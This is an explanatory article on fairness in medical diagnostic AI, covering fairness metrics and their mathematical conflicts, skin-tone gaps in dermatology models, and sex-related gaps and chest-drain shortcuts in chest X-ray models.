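# Diverse training data, fairness measures and the power to diagnose

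## Automated diagnosis and how its fairness is measured

Automated diagnosis is the use of software to estimate from patient data whether someone has a particular disease. The data may be a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole, a recording of speech or laboratory results. Most of this software now relies on machine learning. Developers give a program a large collection of past cases with their diagnoses, instead of writing diagnostic rules by hand, and the program adjusts its calculations until it reproduces those diagnoses well.

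Diagnostic software often works less well for some patients than for others. It tends to work worst for groups that the past cases it learned from left out or misdescribed, including women and people with darker skin. The usual remedy is to add cases from those groups and then check that the software makes errors equally often in every group. To judge that remedy, readers need to know something about how developers build a diagnostic model and what "equally often" means, because the phrase has several incompatible meanings.

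### From cases to a diagnosis

Each training case comes with a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". At the start of training, the model's internal numbers are more or less arbitrary, so its guesses are poor. The training program measures how far each guess is from the label and shifts the internal numbers slightly to reduce the total error over all the cases. After many rounds, the developers have a formula that turns a new patient's data into a score, usually between 0 and 1, which doctors can often read as a probability.

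To turn a score into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the software reports the disease as present. *Applying AI and Guidelines to Assist Medical Students in Recognizing Patients*, the protocol for a trial of software that detects heart failure, gives an example in which the software reports that a patient has a 98% chance of heart failure, which is above the 38% threshold. The 38% figure came from an assumption that catching sick patients and clearing healthy ones matter equally. A team more worried about missed cases than false alarms would have set a lower threshold.

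The developers then test the model on cases it has not seen. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* describes a careful version of this step, in which the researchers set the threshold using the training data and lock it before they look at the held-out cases. This prevents them from picking the threshold that makes the test results look best.

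Testing a diagnostic system also requires a reference standard, the judgement or test that researchers treat as the true diagnosis. According to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the usual design is to give the same participants both the new test and the reference standard within a set period and compare the results. For medical images, *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists several possible reference standards: laboratory examination of tissue, a follow-up examination, another kind of scan, or what later happened to the patient. Where none of these exists, researchers use one or more expert readers, or a program that extracts diagnoses from written reports.

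These sources differ considerably in reliability. *Validation and Development of Claims-Based Algorithms for Identifying Thyroid Eye Disease* used a reference standard that a language-processing program had derived from doctors' notes, with a reported false positive rate of 23.1%. A model that disagreed with that standard might well have been right. It is more troubling when the training labels and the reference standard come from the same source, as they often do, because a model that has learned the source's mistakes then scores well for repeating them.

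### Sensitivity, specificity and what a positive result is worth

Researchers describe a model's performance with proportions such as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model marks as having it; the rest are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model marks as not having it; the rest are false positives. Raising the threshold for a positive result trades sensitivity for specificity. *Using machine learning for detection of Parkinson's disease and mild cognitive impairment* illustrates this with the extremes of a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0 gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity because everyone tests positive, and a threshold of 1 gives the reverse.

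Both proportions start from a person's true condition, which is the very thing that a patient in the clinic does not know. What the patient has is a result. The share of positive results that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it depends on one more quantity, the base rate: the share of a group that has the condition according to the reference standard. If *p* stands for the base rate, correct positives make up sensitivity × *p* of the group, and false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). So

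PPV = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical example, a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people each. The condition affects 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 300 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 270 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 700 |
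| False positives | 90 | 70 |
| All positive results | 180 | 340 |
| PPV | 50% | 79% |

The model recognises illness and health equally well in both groups. Yet a positive result is right half the time for a member of Group A and about four times in five for a member of Group B. Most of Group A is healthy, so even a small error rate among its healthy members produces as many false positives as true positives.

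### Three measures of fairness

Whether this model is fair depends on which proportion should be equal. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) counts 63 fairness measures in the literature on clinical prediction. Only 19 were designed for health care, and all but two compare groups rather than individuals. Three basic ideas recur across these measures.

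One measure requires the model to give the diagnosis to the same share of every group. The model in the table fails, with positive rates of 18% and 34%. A flawless model would also fail, because 10% of one group and 30% of the other have the condition. It could pass only by missing sick people or diagnosing healthy ones, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* judges the measure unsuitable for medical classification. However, the measure has the advantage of not using the reference standard, and Matos and colleagues consider measures of this type more appropriate where the recorded diagnoses may themselves reflect unequal access to care.

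Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalised odds, require the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. The reasoning is that a person's group should not affect their chance of going undetected if they are sick, or of a false alarm if they are healthy. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, these are the most common forms of fairness in clinical prediction. The model in the table meets both. Matos and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error side by side, because a single combined figure is hard to interpret.

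The model falls far short of predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in every group so that a doctor can give a positive result the same weight whoever the patient is.

In practice, researchers accept some difference between groups. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a study of discharge summaries from an Australian hospital, calculated measures of all three types by age, sex and Indigenous status, and counted a result as fair if the ratio between groups was between 0.80 and 1.25. The model in the table has a ratio of 1 for sensitivity and specificity, 0.63 for PPV and 0.53 for the rate of positive results. Under that rule, someone could truthfully call the model fair by reporting only its error rates, or unfair by reporting only its PPV.

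### Why the measures conflict

An argument of this kind broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for either race. Both were right about the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a rating equally likely to be correct for either race could hardly have avoided unequal error rates, because the recorded reoffending rate in the data was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

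Her proof is the PPV formula, rearranged:

1 − specificity = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but different base rates, the right-hand side of the equation differs between them, and so must the specificity. One way to achieve predictive parity in the table's example would be to raise Group A's PPV to 79% while still catching 90% of its sick members. The false positive rate among its healthy members would then have to fall from 10% to about 2.6%. Raising the threshold would also lower sensitivity, so Group A would need a much more discriminating model. With such a model, healthy people in Group B would face almost four times the risk of a false alarm that healthy people in Group A did. The developers could instead let specificity in Group B fall to about 61%, so that 270 of its 700 healthy members received a false positive.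 This would give both groups a PPV of 50% without making anyone better off.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reaches a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The first of its three requirements is that scores be calibrated within each group, meaning that of the people who receive a score of 0.3, three in ten have the condition. The other two are that healthy people have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and that sick people have the same average score, *y*, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*. Two different base rates give two equations, and their only shared solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Even coming close to meeting all three requirements takes nearly equal base rates or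 nearly perfect prediction.

One medical example is a test that estimates people's risk of carrying a disease that more women than men carry. Any such test must have at least one of three flaws: it misstates the risk for at least one sex, it gives non-carriers of one sex higher scores on average than non-carriers of the other, or it gives carriers of one sex higher scores on average than carriers of the other. This applies whether a doctor or a computer makes the estimates.

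*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates disappears if the model produces no false positives. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) adds that equal sensitivity and equal PPV can coexist if false positive rates are allowed to differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every common threshold, the group with the lower base rate has the higher share of false negatives, so in medicine its sick members would go undetected more often. Developers can equalise the error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but then two patients with the same score may receive different diagnoses because they belong to different groups.

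When base rates differ, then, no amount of data removes the conflict unless the model is perfect. Mathematics cannot determine which inequality to accept, so somebody has to decide. It also cannot establish whether the recorded base rates are accurate, because they come from the reference standard. If doctors have overlooked a disease in one group for decades, that group's recorded base rate will be too low.

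### The case for diversifying the data

Developers can diversify training data by adding cases from under-represented groups, either newly collected or synthetic ones that resemble real cases. They can also sample existing cases in fixed proportions from each group, or give more weight to cases from under-represented groups.

People expect this to work because a model fits best the kinds of cases that are most common in its training data. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training cases come from one group and 50 from another, and that an adjustment to the model would correct 19 errors in the large group but cause 10 new ones in the small group. Training favours the adjustment because it reduces total errors by nine, even though it raises the small group's error rate by 20 percentage points. If each case from the small group counts 19 times, so that the two groups have equal weight, the 10 new errors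 count as 190 and training rejects the adjustment. But reweighting adds no patients, so the model still has no examples of forms of the disease that don't appear among those 50, whereas new cases can supply them.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, gives the example of a program trained to detect early Alzheimer's disease from speech. Its developers use recordings of native English speakers, mostly from one region. When doctors across the country begin to use the program, it misclassifies other accents and ways of speaking as signs of the disease. The natural remedy is to add recordings of the missing speakers. The workbook's heart disease example is harder to fix, because the data may omit risk factors that are more common among disadvantaged patients. Adding more patients would not help if nobody had recorded those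 factors.

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Nine of them resampled or reweighted their training data, and all nine reported that it worked, but each study's authors decided what counted as working, with no common criterion. No team in the 35 studies tested its method in real clinical use or asked patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter to them.

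Researchers therefore still need to test, disease by disease, how far diversifying the data equalises errors. Even equal errors would leave questions that better data cannot answer. Matos and colleagues observe that most fairness measures do not capture what happens to patients after the result. Writing about autism, Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes go further in *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), arguing that diversifying the data may neglect "what it means to have the power to diagnose" and who bears the consequences.

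## Skin disease: adding images of darker skin

Dermatology offers some of the strongest evidence for diversifying the data, because doctors diagnose skin disease largely by looking, and a photograph captures much of what they see. The same disease can also look quite different from one patient to another. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is classically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or even off-white on darker skin. A model trained only on images of red rashes has had no chance to learn how the rash looks in other colors.

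Images of darker skin are scarce. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) reports that dark skin makes up less than 8% of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, one of the field's most widely used collections, while light skin makes up more than 70%. Another popular collection, Fitzpatrick 17k, has about 17,000 images from online atlases, but *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) reports that its labelling error rate is above 30%.

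### Photographs with biopsies

Until 2022, no public test collection included biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled such a collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, from the records of Stanford's clinics. They looked for lesions that clinic staff had photographed, usually with a smartphone, before a doctor biopsied them. They sorted the patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

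For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for a lesion on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, and the photographs had to come from the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve. Where no exact match existed, the researchers accepted a similar diagnosis and kept the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions the same. This gave them 207 images of dark skin (48 showing cancer) and 208 of light skin (49 showing cancer). Another 241 unmatched images of intermediate skin types brought the total to 656.

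They then tested three existing models that sort lesions into benign and malignant. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Unlike sensitivity, the AUC does not depend on the chosen threshold.

| | Original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
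|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.75 | 0.62 | – | – |

All three models did far worse on the new images than on their original tests, and worst on dark skin. At its original threshold, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%. Both models also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin, which means they tended to give lower scores to lesions there, cancerous or not. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but it would not have helped DeepDerm tell them from harmless lesions, because its AUC of 0.50 on dark skin is no better than chance.

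A model can have nearly equal error rates on light and dark skin and still miss almost all cancers. HAM 10000 caught 2% of cancers on light skin and 6% on dark skin, with a specificity of 99% on both, because it called nearly every lesion benign.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, gives a reason to doubt that the photographs' origin, rather than skin tone, explains DeepDerm's poor results. Some of that model's training images came from the same Stanford sites as the photographs.

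### What fine-tuning changed

Daneshjou and colleagues first tried to narrow the gap without new images. They retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to help a model perform well across groups, all of which drew equally from each group during training. The AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. This was an imperfect test of reweighting because the old images had no skin-type labels, so the researchers had to use the images' five sources as groups instead. Still, the result is consistent with a basic limit of reweighting, which is that it adds no new patients to the training data.

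Fine-tuning the models on the new images helped much more. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a further, usually smaller, set of cases. The researchers used 60% of their images for this, 20% to choose the best version of the model and 20% to test it, and repeated the procedure with 20 random splits. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they could access it only through its website. For the other two models, the gap between light and dark skin closed, and both ended up performing slightly better on dark skin than on light. Both also outperformed the three dermatologists on dark skin, although the dermatologists saw only the photographs and would normally examine the patient.

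The remedy worked here, though on a modest scale. Each test split held about 40 images of dark skin, around ten of them cancers, and all 20 splits reused photographs from one hospital. DeepDerm's AUC on light skin also rose, from 0.61 to 0.72, so some of the improvement must have come from training on this kind of photograph and lesion. Equal AUC does not ensure equal sensitivity, which also depends on the threshold.

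The biopsies were as important as the range of skin tones. Many developers have dermatologists label training images by eye. If Daneshjou and colleagues had done this, using the majority vote of their three dermatologists, they would have labelled about 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. Such a difference in labelling errors between groups is called label bias. A model trained and tested on these labels would have been marked correct for calling those cancers benign. Biopsies reduce this problem because a pathologist examining tissue under a microscope relies much less on how a cancer is expected to look on the skin.

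But a biopsy can correct a diagnosis only if someone first finds the lesion suspicious enough to sample. Groh and colleagues showed doctors photographs of patients and asked which ones they would send for a biopsy. For cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially fatal cancer that can resemble a rash, both dermatologists and primary-care doctors chose biopsy less often when the skin was dark. A collection of biopsied lesions leaves out the cancers that nobody suspected, and there may be more of those among patients with dark skin.

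### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease

The matching in Diverse Dermatology Images also left a large difference in cancer types between the groups. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were of uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. The models had been trained mostly on common cancers, so the test was harder on dark skin because of the cancer types as well as the skin tone.

Restricting the comparison to common diseases helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from that of skin tone, though it leaves only 16 cancers on dark skin. ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with an AUC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. The dermatologists' AUC also became nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.81, although they still caught a smaller share of the cancers on dark skin (62%, against 93% on light skin). DeepDerm and HAM 10000, which were trained predominantly on images of white patients, still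 had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13. ModelDerm's training images came from both white and Asian patients. So unfamiliar diseases account for part of the original difference, and skin tone probably accounts for some of the rest.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* that differences in disease are a larger problem than differences in skin tone. They took a model trained on skin cancers, left its image processing unchanged, and trained a simple final step to sort images into categories. On familiar cancer images, its balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) was 0.62. It fell to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions missing from its training, where guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14. By contrast, on Diverse Dermatology Images, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed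 by between 0.10 and 0.18 across four models. The worst group was not always the darkest, and for the cancer model it was the lightest.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from a task with seven categories and the other from a choice between benign and malignant. The skin-tone groups were also small, with 55 to 77 test images each, so chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst groups. But Rikhye, Loh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025), using 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their model's errors were associated with certain categories of disease, not with patients' demographics. Its accuracy on photographs patients took themselves was 71%, and rose to 79% when the researchers resampled the cases to match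 the mix of diseases in the model's development data.

Skin tone still matters. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be higher on lighter skin. But the disease findings change which images are worth collecting. A clinic whose patients mostly have eczema and fungal infections would gain little from a model fine-tuned on more images of cancers, whatever the skin colour. Kunwor and colleagues found that models already trained on a broad range of skin diseases needed only about ten labelled examples per category to reach most of their attainable accuracy, so a small clinic could collect enough local data to be useful. However, they used American images for this and have not yet tried it in the poorer settings they have in mind.

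### Synthetic images

Images of rare diseases on dark skin are hard to collect, so some researchers generate them. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. They trained it to produce images for a given diagnosis and, in some versions, a given characteristic such as the patient's sex. They then generated equal numbers of images for each sex, keeping diseases as common as in the original data, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

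The labelled cases in the skin experiment came from remote consultations in Hawaii and California and covered 27 conditions. The researchers deliberately skewed the data by keeping at most 100 cases from the under-represented sex. Adding synthetic images improved sensitivity to three high-risk cancers by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on a separate set of 6,639 Australian images. It also narrowed the gap between the sexes in the Australian set by a factor of 7.5. Repeating the real cases from the smaller group, a form of reweighting, narrowed the gap only slightly.

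These impressive numbers concern sex, though people sometimes take them as evidence about skin tone. The diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian collection, so the setting was not entirely new to the system. The labels came from clinicians' combined opinions instead of biopsies, so the clinicians' blind spots could have passed into the synthetic images too.

A more basic limit is that a generator learns from existing pictures, so if none of them shows how a disease looks on dark skin, it has to extrapolate. It may copy a rash as it appears on light skin onto darker skin and label the image with confidence. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may produce incorrect images for some combinations of disease and group, and they recommend synthetic images only as a supplement to collecting real ones. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*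 also points to evidence that synthetic skin images can be unreliable for diagnosis.

Newer projects address skin tone directly. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* adapted an image generator to the few dark-skin images in the ISIC archive. Models trained with the generated images were better at outlining lesions in real images, a useful task but an easier one than deciding whether a lesion is cancer. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery* starts from the biopsy-confirmed Stanford images and tests on 364 expert-checked images from Fitzpatrick 17k, partly because earlier synthetic collections had left out rare diseases and some skin tones.

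*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that its model, designed with fairness in mind, reversed the usual gap. One of its two test sets contained only the ten most common diseases in Fitzpatrick 17k, so it left out the uncommon conditions that had caused so much trouble in the Stanford data.

Several of these projects rely on the same 656 photographs from 570 patients at one centre. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* notes that the released data omit race, sex and the part of the body. Nobody can therefore use them to check whether a model fails dark-skinned women in particular.

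### Changing the mix on purpose

Fine-tuning experiments add new skin tones, new diseases and a new camera all at once, which makes the effect of representation hard to isolate. Earlier researchers had isolated it better by varying only the share of men and women in sets of chest X-rays. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) did the same for skin lesions in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They used 35,884 images from the ISIC archive to build seven training sets of equal size, ranging from all men to all women, each with as many cancers as benign lesions and the same balance of ages. They tested every model on the same evenly mixed images and repeated the experiment five times with different random selections.

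When men made up 75% or more of the training set, the basic model performed better for men. With equal numbers, it performed about equally well for both sexes, as we would expect if diversifying the data helps. But training sets with 75% or 95% women produced no comparable advantage for women. One appeared only when the researchers left men out altogether, and it was smaller than the advantage men had when women were left out.

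The results for age were different. The researchers divided patients into five age brackets and built training sets that favoured the young, favoured the old or represented all brackets equally. Patients aged 50 or under got the most accurate results every time, even when they supplied only 5% of the training images. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment hide the signs of cancer on older skin. If so, each picture of an older patient contains less visible information, and adding more of these pictures will not fully make up for that.

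The researchers also tried two training schemes that used the patient's sex directly. One had the model predict sex alongside the diagnosis, and the other penalised it for retaining information about sex. Again, neither helped much when men dominated the data. When only 5% of the training set were women, the first scheme could not learn to recognise women reliably, so it had little information about sex to use.

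Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests, and the patterns weakened or changed on images from Brazil and Italy. They also cite an earlier test of a commercial system trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, which showed no significant difference between the sexes. Having enough images of a group may be sufficient even if they remain a minority of the training data.

### Doctors using an equally accurate model

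In most clinics a model's output goes to a doctor, who may accept or ignore it. Groh and colleagues tested how doctors use that output. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, among others, and showed them photographs from a set of 364 that covered 46 skin diseases, mainly inflammatory ones. For each picture, doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion and chose to make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it.

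Following Daneshjou and colleagues, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on 31,219 diverse images. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) and 56% of those of light skin (all other types).

| | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, without the model | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, with the model | 36% | 22% |
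| Shortfall on dark skin, without the model | 5 points | 3 points |
| Effect of the model on the shortfall | No significant change | 5 points wider |

The first two rows cover the eight main diseases and the third covers all the images. Accuracy was low throughout because the doctors had a single photograph, no medical history and no list of options to choose from. Both kinds of doctor became considerably more accurate with the model's help. But the primary-care doctors gained five percentage points less on dark skin than on light skin, even though the model performed equally well on both.

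A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right half the time for every skin tone, and a doctor working alone is right for 15% of patients with light skin and 12% of those with dark skin. When the doctor is wrong and the model is right, the doctor accepts the correction 30% of the time on light skin but only 20% of the time on dark skin. For light skin, the model's help adds 85% × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 13 points, to reach 28%. For dark skin, it adds 88% × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 9 points, to reach 21%. The gap grows from 3 points to 7, although the model is equally accurate for both groups.

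Groh and colleagues offer a possible reason for such a difference. A doctor who receives a suggestion still has to judge whether the disease fits the picture. Dermatologists are better able to do this than generalists, who may not know what they can rule out on dark skin. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but other results fit it. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when working alone, and 67% of primary-care doctors thought their training on non-white patients had been insufficient, compared with 33% of dermatologists.

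The order of the buttons on the screen also affected the results. When the option to replace the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, the leading diagnoses doctors made with the model's help were less accurate, by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 points among primary-care doctors. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this effect or the wider gap. Developers often promote skin software as a way to help non-specialists where dermatologists are scarce, and the gap widened among those non-specialists.

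## Chest X-rays: adding images of women

Women are much better represented in collections of chest X-rays than dark skin is in collections of skin photographs. They account for about 40% or more of the images in the three public collections that most researchers use. Because both sexes have plenty of images, researchers can build training sets with any share of women and measure how that share affects the results.

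The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released the oldest of the three collections, which has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. The third, MIMIC-CXR, comes from a hospital in Boston. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used 365,643 of its images in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. A program labelled all three collections by searching radiologists' reports for mentions of disease, so some labels are wrong.

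### From all men to all women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used the NIH and CheXpert images to test what happens when one sex is scarce in the training data. They trained three common designs of neural network, a type of program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. The training sets ranged from all men to all women in steps of 25 percentage points. Every NIH set had 48,568 images and every CheXpert set had 27,147, with as many cases of each disease among women as among men, so neither the amount of data nor the mix of diseases could explain a difference in the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUC for each sex.

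Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other, regardless of the network design or image collection. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, its results, averaged over all diseases, were significantly worse than with a model trained on equal numbers. A balanced set served each sex about as well as a set made up entirely of that sex. Replacing half of the images in an all-male set with images of women therefore improved results for women without measurably worsening them for men.

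Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that regulators should explicitly recommend balanced training data. They pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for this kind of software did not list sex among the variables developers should report. Their results are a good reason not to leave women out, but they give less reason to expect a large benefit from adding more women to the public collections, where the share of women is already well above 25%.

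### Breast tissue and chest drains

Balancing the training images by sex also failed to close some gaps. Models trained on the NIH images detected pneumothorax better in men even when all the training images showed women. In this condition, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Some researchers suspected that breast tissue caused the gap, because it absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs behind it underexposed.

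Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 images, so the researchers kept one per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if they could. They then trained models on sets with no women, half women or only women. If imbalance were the only cause of the gaps, the models would have done better on whichever sex dominated the training data, but for most diseases they did not. For pneumothorax, the models did better on men in the NIH images and better on women in CheXpert, regardless of the mix.

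This reversal counts against any anatomical explanation, because women's bodies differ from men's in the same ways at both hospitals. The researchers also cropped the bottom two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. When they trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only with the NIH test images, whichever collection the models were trained on. Weng and colleagues concluded that something specific to each collection was responsible, though they did not know what.

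In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the trapped air out, as a likely cause. They clustered images that the model represented similarly, then compared the clusters where it performed best and worst. Drains were unusually common in some clusters and rare in others. The model gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

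| Share of images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, patients with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, patients with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, patients without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

The rates of chest drains are consistent with the reversal between the two datasets. In the NIH images, men with pneumothorax had drains more often than women with it, which made the disease easier to spot in men. In CheXpert, men *without* pneumothorax had drains more often than women without it, and the model gave these men misleadingly high scores. When Olesen and colleagues tested on CheXpert images with equal proportions of drains for men and women, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. They could not repeat this test on the NIH images because drains were not labelled for patients without pneumothorax.

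Adding women's X-rays would do little to fix a model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. It would also leave a more serious problem, which is that a drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. The lower figure better indicates how the model would perform on undiagnosed patients. The training data here lack images of untreated patients of either sex.

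The cables of heart monitors may be another such clue. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, cables appeared in 95% of the disease-free images that the model handled worst and in 10% of those it handled best. Olesen and colleagues suspect that the cables contribute to the sex gap for atelectasis, but they did not test this by balancing the data for cables.

Newer models often show little difference between men and women. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.825 for men and 0.824 for women on the official NIH test images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) trained a model on CheXpert images to detect an enlarged heart, and its results for men and women differed by at most two points on each of four measures. However, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found better results for men in the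 NIH, CheXpert and PadChest collections. The gap was largest in CheXpert, which has the lowest share of women, and the paper attributes such gaps to representation. Representation may be part of the explanation, but CheXpert's share of women is only a few points lower than NIH's, and the two collections differ in many other ways.

A racial group's size in a dataset is also a poor guide to how well models perform for that group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images or describe them. The models almost always performed best for Black patients in MIMIC, though the collection has more than twice as many images of white patients.

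### Removing a group altogether

If scarcity were a major cause of unequal results, removing a group from the training data should make that group's results much worse. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested this in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025) with seven datasets common in fairness research. Two contain medical images and the rest contain records on topics such as income, credit and crime. The researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training cases but left the group in the test data. The table shows how far the group's sensitivity fell below the advantaged group's, averaged over ten runs. For the non-medical data, "sensitivity" means the share of favourable outcomes, such as a high income, that the model predicted correctly.

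| Data | Group removed | None removed | 20% removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Women | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k skin images | Dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Adult (income) | Women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Adult (income) | Unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | African Americans | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
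| Crime (local crime rates) | Communities not classed as white | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment) | People not classed as white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| German (credit) | People aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The gap widened significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, one of them on the NIH X-rays. With every woman removed, the model's sensitivity fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for women and from 0.46 to 0.45 for men, so it missed about five more of every 100 cases of disease in women. This agrees with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that leaving women out does harm. But Ceccon and colleagues did not keep the training sets the same size, so some of the loss may come from having fewer images overall. The harm was also smaller than many people would expect. Giving a false "healthy" label to a fifth of the positive cases among women widened the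 gap more, to 0.09.

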